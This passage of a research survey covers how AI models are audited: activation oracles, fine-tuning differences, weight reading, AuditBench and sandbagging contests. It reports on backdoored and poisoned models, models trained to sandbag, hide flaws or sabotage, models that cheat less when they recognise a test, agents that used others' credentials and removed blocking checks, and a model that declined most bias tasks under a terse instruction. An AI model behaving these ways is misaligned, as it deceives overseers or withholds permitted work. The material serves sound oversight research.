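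Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer appeared gave a much better measure of confidence. The best results came from giving the oracle a list of the 20 possible words and comparing the probability of each, which more than doubled accuracy in some cases. However, an auditor who could list the possible secrets would already know a lot about the problem. Accuracy also depended on which layer the vectors came from. One oracle scored 41 per cent with vectors from three-quarters of the way through the model, but 6 per cent with vectors from halfway.

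Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, note that an oracle may also mislead an auditor by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text, in which case the auditor learns no more than from reading the text. Their improved training made answers more specific and reduced invented details, but the oracles still invented details often. When they kept only the answers on which at least eight out of ten attempts agreed, 94 per cent were correct, compared with 47 per cent without this filter, but the filter discarded about four-fifths of the cases. Even with extra training on narrow tasks, the oracles did not beat simple linear probes.

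A negative answer from an activation oracle is weak evidence. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what a model's activations represent and what an oracle can put into words. Bauer and colleagues found that some oracles tended to answer "No" whatever the question. In a test for flattery, one oracle's answers were right half the time, no better than chance. But when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", the AUROC was 0.83. The oracle had therefore picked up useful information that its answers did not convey.

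An oracle's answer can also depend on how a question is worded. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to assess whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. The study presents the two options in both orders and averages the results, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last.

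### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If an auditor has an earlier version of the model, subtracting its activations from those of the current version can show what the later training added. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran both versions on the first few words of 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, recorded the vectors at the middle layer, and averaged the difference at each of the first five positions:

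δ = average of (*h* after fine-tuning − *h* before fine-tuning).

They then interpreted δ in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that made the model repeat whatever it received, which produced a list of related words. They also added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests, which exaggerated whatever the fine-tuning had taught it. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke with a sales pitch for high-growth stocks.

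An AI agent based on GPT-5 read these results, put up to five prompts to both versions and wrote down what the fine-tuning seemed to be for. Another model compared the agent's answer with the actual purpose. The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models that had learned false facts, bad advice, a secret word or a preference for cats. The agent identified the broad aim for 91 per cent of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

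The model with a preference for cats had acquired it through subliminal learning, by training on lists of numbers. The agent still identified the preference from the activation differences, without asking the model any questions.

Minder and colleagues warn that these cases were unusually easy. All the documents in each fine-tuning set shared a theme, and they suspect that the models learned to keep that theme active all the time. To test this, they reset the part of the activations that lay along δ to its original value. The fine-tuned models then became worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text.

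The traces faded when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. One unrelated document for every ten weakened them considerably. When half the data was unrelated, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject. Karvonen and colleagues got similar results on models whose fine-tuning data was half ordinary chat. On those models, both this method and an activation oracle averaged 2 out of 5, enough to identify a subject such as risky finance.

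Broad fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. A company's normal post-training is broad in this way, so the score of 91 per cent is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a commercial model. A developer who wanted to hide a narrow change could also mix the training data for it with other data, although in some experiments this made the model learn the change less well.

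If the developer has not kept the version from immediately before the suspect training, an auditor could ask for the original base model instead. For five kinds of false fact, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model, even though the difference then included all of the developer's post-training.

### How much does access improve an audit?

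Goyal and colleagues studied what an auditor gains from more access, and whether more data or computing power could replace access that a developer refuses. They defined access by how far into the model the auditor can see, data by the number of queries or transcripts available, and computing power by the number of weights in the auditor's probe.

For each audit task, the researchers choose a measure of success, such as AUROC, and train probes with every combination of the three resources. They can also vary the probe's design and keep the best result for each combination. On a chart, they draw lines connecting combinations that give the same result. If an auditor with deep access and few queries does as well as one with little access and many queries, a developer could offer more queries instead of deeper access. The results are lower bounds, because a better method might achieve more with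 the same resources.

In all three tasks, the lowest level of access included only the model's output. The next level added the numerical score or word probabilities behind the output. Further levels added hidden layers (those between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

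gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps. They then used a probe to estimate each classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries and the classifier's responses.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A lender could do this by returning the decision for a similar applicant instead of the one the auditor asked about. To make the swap hard to catch, the developer chose a nearby input for which the model made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The task used 1,500 small classifiers.

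The third task was to detect lies told by four open language models, each with 24 to 72 billion weights. The probes received the question and the reply but not the system prompt that had instructed the model to lie or be truthful.

| Task and measure | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error) | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is large enough | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
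| Swapped answers (AUROC) | 0.50 from outputs alone; +0.08 with the numerical score, +0.06 with the last hidden layer, +0.05 with the first | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little, except for the smallest probes |
| Lies (AUROC) | +0.13 with the hidden layer nearest the output; 0.01 or less for each further layer | +0.17 without hidden layers, +0.06 with them | At most +0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

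Access to the model's internals made little difference to the fairness estimates because a fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor can measure it with enough queries. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires audits for this kind of bias. On this evidence, those auditors should ask for more queries before they ask for activations.

Probes given only the outputs did no better than chance at catching swapped answers, however many queries they had, because a plain yes or no doesn't show which input produced it. The first hidden layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and retains details that later layers discard. In this experiment, the developer handed over the real activations for the swapped input. Goyal and colleagues argue that inventing consistent activations for many layers would be harder than changing an answer, but they did not test a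 developer who tried to do so.

For detecting lies, access to one hidden layer more than made up for having far fewer transcripts. Probes with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer reached an AUROC of 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 of probes with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layer. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer reached 0.98. The benefit of access depended on the model. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral, so a rule about access that suited one model could be wrong for another.

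The lie detectors worked much less well on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues trained these probes on instructed lies, then tested them on three other kinds. In these, a model denied knowing something when the user had stated a harmful purpose, chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, or claimed the opposite of its usual description of itself. With full access and the maximum amount of data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on instructed lies to 0.67 on the new kinds. When the lie was a changed answer, the AUROC was 0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for the Mistral model, no better than guessing.

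More training data often made this problem worse. At access levels that included hidden layers, it lowered the scores on new lies by an average of 0.015 to 0.028. More access also lowered the scores on the different-answer lies. The researchers suggest that the probes became more closely fitted to one kind of lie, and perhaps to traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor who tested such a probe only on instructed lies would think it nearly perfect, but the model's lies in a real audit may not be of that kind.

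The exact figures need some caution because two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third, lie detection, used transcripts from a benchmark. The charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination, selected on the test data, so a typical probe would do worse. Goyal and colleagues tested levels of access only up to activations, and did not test what an auditor gains from the weights, the training data or internal documents.

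### Reading the weights directly

In November 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra could look at the raw weights of small networks and identify what the networks were trained to do. If this worked on large models, an auditor could look for dangerous behaviour without the risk of running the model. Goworek and colleagues spent three days checking and extending the claim.

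Goworek and colleagues first confirmed that Astra could name the game that a small network had learned to play. It was right in all 12 attempts, but its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights. Most of the information came from the network's first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the game board, and a person could see much the same thing in a simple heatmap of those weights. When they trained networks on three games of their own, Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game, but wrongly inferred that the player caught moles by stepping on them.

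The researchers then gave Astra two language models, each with 190 million weights written out as plain text, and told it that one was poisoned. Astra could read and write files but not run code. The poison followed Souly and colleagues' design, in which a trigger phrase makes the model produce gibberish.

| What Astra had to pick out | Correct |
|---|---|
| A model with poisoned text mixed in throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
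| A model with poisoned text added after its training | 7 of 10 |
| A malicious add-on, which made a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An add-on with a backdoor | 13 of 32, and 17 of 32 with more reasoning |

Random guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 about 17 per cent of the time, and Goworek and colleagues say that this result is not good evidence that Astra did better than chance. They think the task was harder because the two models were nearly identical. A little extra training had made small changes across all the weights. The model poisoned throughout its training came from a separate run and differed much more from the clean one.

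Astra never found the trigger phrase, and it misunderstood what the poisoned models did. In the successful cases, it noticed that training had altered some rarely used tokens in one model but not in the other, and it mistook these tokens for the trigger. They probably came from the poisoned examples, which contained gibberish that the researchers had drawn from the model's whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that the extra training had taught the model to stop writing early. It could not explain what the malicious add-ons made a model do.

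An auditor would usually face a harder problem than Astra, which knew that exactly one of two models was bad and had a clean model for comparison. The models it examined were also thousands of times smaller than the largest open models. But Astra had no tools, and it might do better if it could run code on the weights. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the models under test, wrote most of the code for the experiments, and nobody outside the project had reviewed it.

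*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) separated the effect of seeing a network's weights from the effect of being able to run calculations. Liu and Yang trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Some networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high. Astra had to describe what each network computed, either from the weights alone or with a tool that ran numerical code. The tool gave access to the weights in some runs and only to the network's predictions in others.

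Without the tool, Astra found the relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. It became unreliable at 3,457 weights, finding a relationship between two laboratory values in only one of three attempts. With the tool, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks with no planted relationship. It did as well when given only the predictions as when given the weights.

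The same was true in a test closer to a real audit. Liu and Yang trained one network on records that left out some deaths of women farmers over 65, so that it underestimated their risk. With the tool, Astra identified this group in all six attempts, three with the weights and three without. It raised one false alarm in six attempts on a network without the bias. A short program that checked combinations of characteristics found nearly the same group in less than a second, although it put the age limit at 70. Its writers knew what form the bias took, whereas Astra had to design its own search.

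Liu and Yang also found that instructions could change the result. With a one-sentence instruction and no tool, Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or repairing a bias, often saying that the question had no unique answer. It declined none when given a longer instruction to make reasonable assumptions and continue. An auditor who used the shorter instruction might have concluded that the model couldn't do the tasks.

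Liu and Yang cite another study of clinical networks, which found that reading the weights worked better than making a limited number of queries without tools. They conclude that what matters is how much computation and how many queries an auditor can use. This agrees with Goyal and colleagues' result for fairness gaps, where the answer could also be found from the outputs.

Neither result carries over easily to backdoors in language models. The clinical networks had at most 20 inputs, such as age and laboratory values, and Astra could vary these systematically until the bias appeared. Nobody can try every phrase that might trigger a backdoor in a language model. Deeper access would not always solve the problem either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under cryptographic assumptions that, for some families of models,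 no efficient test can detect certain backdoors, even with the complete model and its training data.

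## How often do auditors find a problem that is known to be there?

Researchers can measure an auditor's accuracy with a blind test, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and ask an auditor who does not know what it is to find it. They cannot score an audit of a commercial model this way, because nobody has a complete list of its faults to compare with the auditor's findings. If researchers include some harmless models in a blind test, they can also count false alarms. This matters because an auditor who called every model dangerous would never miss a dangerous one.

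In most of these tests, auditors get the finished model but not its training data. The results therefore measure how well people and programs can examine a model, but provide little evidence about what full disclosure would add.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models for *AuditBench*, while earlier blind tests used only a handful. They started from an open model with 70 billion weights and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two copies learned it from example conversations and two from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every copy not to admit the behaviour when asked, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

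The auditor was an investigator agent, which is a language model that questions another model, uses whatever tools the researchers provide and reports what it finds. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, had already described such agents, one of which found seven of ten planted behaviours. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. It could write system prompts for the model under audit and hold long conversations with it. In most runs it also had one extra tool, but it never had the training data. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour.

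| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which one of ten guesses was right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

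The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the auditor supplies the first words of the model's answer. The helper is another language model that writes many different prompts, runs them and returns the results.

White-box tools, such as sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, helped on only some models. Among models with the weaker training against admitting the problem, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on those that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference on those that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

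How the researchers had trained a model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admission. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs overall, with rates above 80 per cent on both groups of document-trained models and much lower rates on the others. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

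The scoring is generous because a run with nine wrong guesses and one right guess counts as a success. A real auditor would have to decide which of the ten to report. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. But a larger model than Haiku 4.5, given more time, might well find more of the planted behaviours.

### Why useful evidence may not lead to a finding

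Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest several causes.

Agents often failed to use a tool or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model made up for much of this by trying many varied prompts on its own.

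A tool can also distract an agent from a better approach. Agents given Petri's conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents given the conversations used some of their questions on ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, which the agents then investigated.

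An agent that reads the right evidence may still not work out what it means. One model wrote the expected test answers into its programs instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents then asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of another model described its growing enthusiasm during a conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

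When an agent did follow up a clue, it could find the planted behaviour far more often. One model had a planted scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with either text completion or prefilling and a helper. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour, but with user sampling, the model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version.

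An auditor should therefore be cautious about tools tested only in isolation. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, for example, activation oracles usually beat other methods when the researchers chose the questions. But in AuditBench, where the agent had to find the right question, oracles did worse overall than the best black-box tools.

### Newer tools

One way to narrow the gap is to have the model describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in several hundred copies of one model, then trained one small add-on that made these copies describe their planted behaviours. An auditor can attach the same add-on to a new model fine-tuned from the same original. The auditor needs the new model's weights to do this, but not its training data.

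With this add-on, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool in the same paper and 44 per cent for the best earlier white-box tool. Its lead over black-box methods is uncertain, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for text completion with a helper. But the result shows a white-box tool can at least match the best black-box ones. In *WaXup*, a later paper, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) made extra training examples by averaging the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models, which raised the share of correct self-descriptions on AuditBench models by 4.7 percentage points.

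The add-on did less well at explaining why a model behaved as it did. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a model with odd habits that all came from a hidden aim of exploiting known biases in the program that scored its answers during training. With the add-on, the model's answers disclosed 16 of 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but never disclosed the aim.

Anthropic tested whether its own agents could find the underlying aim of a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, whose habits included putting chocolate in every recipe. Some agents used a tool, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, that translates activations into readable text. Without access to the model's training data, these agents found the aim in 12 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Agents with only conversations or a sparse autoencoder almost never found it.

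Some of Anthropic's agents could also search the training data. Agents that could search only the pre-training text did better than agents that could also search the post-training data. The documents that had taught the model about the biases were in the pre-training text, and a search for "reward model" usually found them almost at once. The agents with access to both seemed to assume that the fault came from the post-training data, and mostly searched that data.

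Training data can also help an agent decide what to test. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer could use this to remove safeguards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an agent that tries to detect such attacks. The agent could question the model before and after fine-tuning, and it used the customer's dataset to choose its questions. It detected about half of the harmful fine-tuning jobs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That false-alarm rate is low, and the AuditBench results don't include one. But about half of the attacks would still have succeeded, even though the agent had read all the fine-tuning data.

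### The sandbagging game

Sandbagging models, which perform below their real ability, have been harder to identify. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its partners. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones. To prove that the sandbagging models were hiding an ability, the team had to show that they scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a secret password.

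The auditing team of three or four people did not know which models were which or how the first team had trained them. They had the models' weights and test results, and a weaker model that they knew to be honest. They spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. They caught one of the two sandbaggers but wrongly flagged all three harmless models, so they classified one of the five models correctly. A probe had correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but probes also gave false alarms, and the auditors could not tell how much to trust them.

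The auditors then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also fine-tune the models. This let them identify the sandbagger they had missed, and their score rose to two out of five. An auditor who called every model a sandbagger would have got the same score.

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question was nevertheless enough to bring the sandbagging models up to full performance. A model cannot learn much chemistry or programming from one example, so the models must already have had the ability. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, because a model can do badly on a test for other reasons and improve with a little training. An auditor who sees a score rise after training therefore cannot tell whether the model had been sandbagging, unless the auditor knows how much the same model would have improved if it had not been.

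This matters less if the auditor wants to know what the model can do, rather than whether it was hiding something. The score after fine-tuning measures what the model can do in either case, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training as a precaution. But the training example has to come from the same test. Training on other tests did not reliably restore performance, and neither did training the models not to refuse requests. For the most dangerous tasks, an auditor may have trouble obtaining even one correct answer.

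Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for some other reason. Their tests had clear right answers. One team of auditors examined only ten models, five of them in a practice round, which is too few to calculate a reliable detection rate.

Researchers later tested the same models with Shenoy and colleagues' add-on attached. The two sandbaggers described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of their answers, compared with 15.8 per cent for similar models that did not sandbag. An auditor could treat this difference as a reason to look more closely, but the add-on did not identify what the models were hiding, and the researchers knew in advance which models were the sandbaggers.

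Auditors who see only a model's output have a harder task. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) made models that pretended not to know about a subject, such as athletes or wars, and collected short stories the models wrote on other subjects. They trained a classifier to tell these stories from those of honest models. When a prompt had told the model to hide its knowledge, the classifier had some success on models with about 8 billion weights but did no better than chance on any model with more than 70 billion. Ten graduate students who examined a small model's stories were right 64 per cent of the time. Ashok and colleagues conclude that auditors should have the weights, so that they can question a model without a hidden prompt.

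### Models that did not hide, and research that did

Auditors do much better when nobody has trained the model to hide the problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but not to conceal it. They also included two harmless models in the test. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the models. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits used these and the agent's reports to classify all five correctly within two hours.

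Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always mentioned the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but not in its overall report on the other two. Even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often in other ways, so the average scores of those two saboteurs did not stand out. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An auditor who received only the overall report would have missed both.

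An auditor with full disclosure would also have to judge the developer's own experiments. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well auditors do this by giving them records of research projects instead of models. A researcher carried out ten projects honestly, then produced 12 versions designed to reach a false conclusion. Auditors had 90 minutes to examine each record, which contained the report, code, results and a log of the researcher's activity. They could use AI assistants and rerun experiments.

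The 25 auditors completed 104 audits, with an AUROC of 0.59, not significantly better than chance. They fully identified 17 per cent of the deliberate flaws. Claude Fable 5.1, working without people and unable to run experiments, had an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32 per cent of the flaws, but the test was too small to establish that it was better than the auditors. Different auditors found different flaws, so taking the better of two people's answers for each flaw raised the average score, which included half marks for partial answers, from 21.9 to 33.9 per cent.

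One person who already knew the honest results produced all the false versions, so other saboteurs might be easier to catch. Still, the auditors had nearly everything a developer could give them about an experiment. Even with a complete record of an internal safety test, an auditor may not be able to tell in an hour and a half whether the test's conclusion is sound.

### Models that recognise a test

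All of these methods assume that a model behaves during an audit much as it does elsewhere. That assumption can fail when a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs, for example, reasoned that a suspicious request might be a test, and that refusing it could earn the trust it needed for real sabotage later.

Models in 2026 often recognised tests. For each new model, Anthropic has an AI investigator with white-box tools search the transcripts of its automated audit for signs that the model treated the situation as a test. A second model then judges whether this affected the audited model's choices. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the second model found such an effect in 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1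 and 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in less than 1 per cent of real conversations on Claude.ai, although it used a different measure and an earlier model.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness has also risen in Chinese models, from almost none to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

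These percentages do not measure how much better or worse a model behaves because it recognises a test, and cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing so little about this. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says the effects on behaviour appeared modest but the trend is worth watching. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company suppressed the activations associated with being tested and repeated its audit. In a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. The first audit may therefore have made the model look slightly safer than it was, although Anthropic notes that the suppression may have removed something the model also uses to recognise genuine misuse.

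A later model reacted much more strongly in one experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but an auditor who relied on an obvious test could have badly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats.

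OpenAI found an error in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that two researchers tested whether six models would respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of real programming work. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases. Yet all six did worse on the test than in the real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

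This may be because the models often misunderstood the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text, perhaps because they mistook the warning for such an instruction. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

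An auditor therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by marking every result down slightly. Records of real use are a better check, but an outside auditor needs the developer's permission to see them, and they contain few examples of rare behaviour.

### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

These tests measure how well auditors find behaviours that researchers invented, which may differ from the problems that arise by accident in ordinary training.

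Planted behaviours may be easier to find than problems that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant them by fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, and Minder and colleagues found that this can leave clear traces in a model's activations. A problem that developed over months of varied training might leave none. Investigators in AuditBench also know that each model has something wrong with it. An experiment by Shenoy and colleagues suggests that this kind of advantage can be large. Their add-on normally learns to describe changes made to a particular original model. When the original already contained two planted behaviours, the rate of correct descriptions fell from 22 to 8 per cent for one and from 26 to 10 per cent for the other.

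In other ways, planted behaviours may be harder to find than those that arise from a developer's ordinary training, which isn't meant to hide anything from auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to admit what they did, and Taylor and colleagues' first team set out to defeat the auditors. Taylor and colleagues also point out that they trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models never had to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might write down its plan, and an auditor could read it.

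Auditors do find problems that nobody planted. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's tool for translating activations showed that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker early in the prompt. Researchers guessed that some training examples paired English questions with answers in other languages, and later found such examples. OpenAI's auditing agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records, according to Infobae. But nobody knows how many problems these audits missed. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) adds that such findings depend on the auditors' access and resources, and do not show how often the problems occur in real use.

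How much the objection matters depends on what an auditor is looking for. A planted behaviour closely resembles one that a dishonest developer or an attacker has trained into a model to deceive auditors, so the sandbagging game is a serious warning about that risk. For accidental problems, the results are more useful for comparing tools than for estimating how many problems an audit will miss.

### What a clean audit is worth

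Even a rough detection rate makes it possible to calculate how much reassurance an auditor should take from finding nothing. Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a certain problem. Let *d* be the chance that the audit finds the problem if it is there, and *f* the chance of a false alarm if it is not. After a clean audit, the chance that the problem is there is

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

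Suppose that *p* is 10 per cent and there are no false alarms. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have the problem. An auditor with a detection rate of 58 per cent finds it in 58 of them and passes the other 42, along with the 900 models without it. The problem is therefore present in 42 of the 942 models that pass, or about 4.5 per cent. With a detection rate of 22 per cent, it is present in 78 of 978, or about 8 per cent, so a clean audit lowers the original estimate of 10 per cent only slightly.

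The table repeats the calculation with rates from three of the tests. These rates are only for illustration, because none of the tests measured audits of commercial models. AuditBench had no harmless models, so its false-alarm rate of zero is an assumption that favours the auditor.

| Source of the borrowed rates | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a problem after a clean audit | Chance of a problem after an alarm |
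|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, best tool | 58% | 0% (assumed) | 4.5% | 100% |
| AuditBench, hardest models | 22% | 0% (assumed) | 8.0% | 100% |
| Agent with the fine-tuning dataset | 50% | 1% | 5.3% | 85% |
| People checking research records | 51% | 31% | 7.3% | 15% |

If auditors flag nearly a third of harmless cases, as in the last row, most of their alarms are wrong, and a developer would have some reason to ignore them. The share of false alarms rises when real cases are rare. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues calculate that if only 1 per cent of research records contained sabotage, about 1.6 per cent of those flagged at a similar threshold would be genuine cases.

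An average detection rate also hides large differences between problems. With ordinary chat, the AuditBench agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. If an audit with that success rate found no such concern, the chance that the model had it would fall from 10 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The agent found scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, so failing to find it would lower the chance only from 10 per cent to 9.4 per cent.

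Repeating an audit helps only if the second has a fair chance of finding what the first missed. If two independent audits, each with a 58 per cent chance of detecting a problem, both found nothing, the original 10 per cent probability of a problem would fall to 1.9 per cent. But the same agent with the same tools will probably miss the same things again, so an auditor may gain more by changing the method. When the AuditBench agent used Petri's conversations, it found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60, but found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 runs, up from 17.

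## What have outside reviewers learned inside AI companies?

Published reviews of commercial models show which questions outsiders could settle with the access they had, and where they had to take a company's word. Unlike the results of blind tests, the reviewers' conclusions can't be checked against known answers.

Most of these reviews come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR takes no payment for them, but companies give it free use of their models. *Featured Research*, METR's list of its work, goes back to tests of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. The terms vary by review. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, and that outside evaluators often get limited access, little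 information and little time.

### Four levels of assurance

The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs), offer a way to compare reviews.

| Level | What the auditor relies on and examines | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company; conclusions mainly about one system | The peak of current practice |
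| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, and the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

More access helps an auditor reach a higher level but does not guarantee it. An auditor who reads a company's internal figures without checking how staff produced them is still relying on the company's word.

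### Testing GPT-5 before release

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. METR mostly tests how much a model can do without human help and whether it could speed up AI research. One of its measures is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-5 a time horizon of 214 minutes, although METR later corrected its figures for recent models, lowering them by up to 20 per cent.

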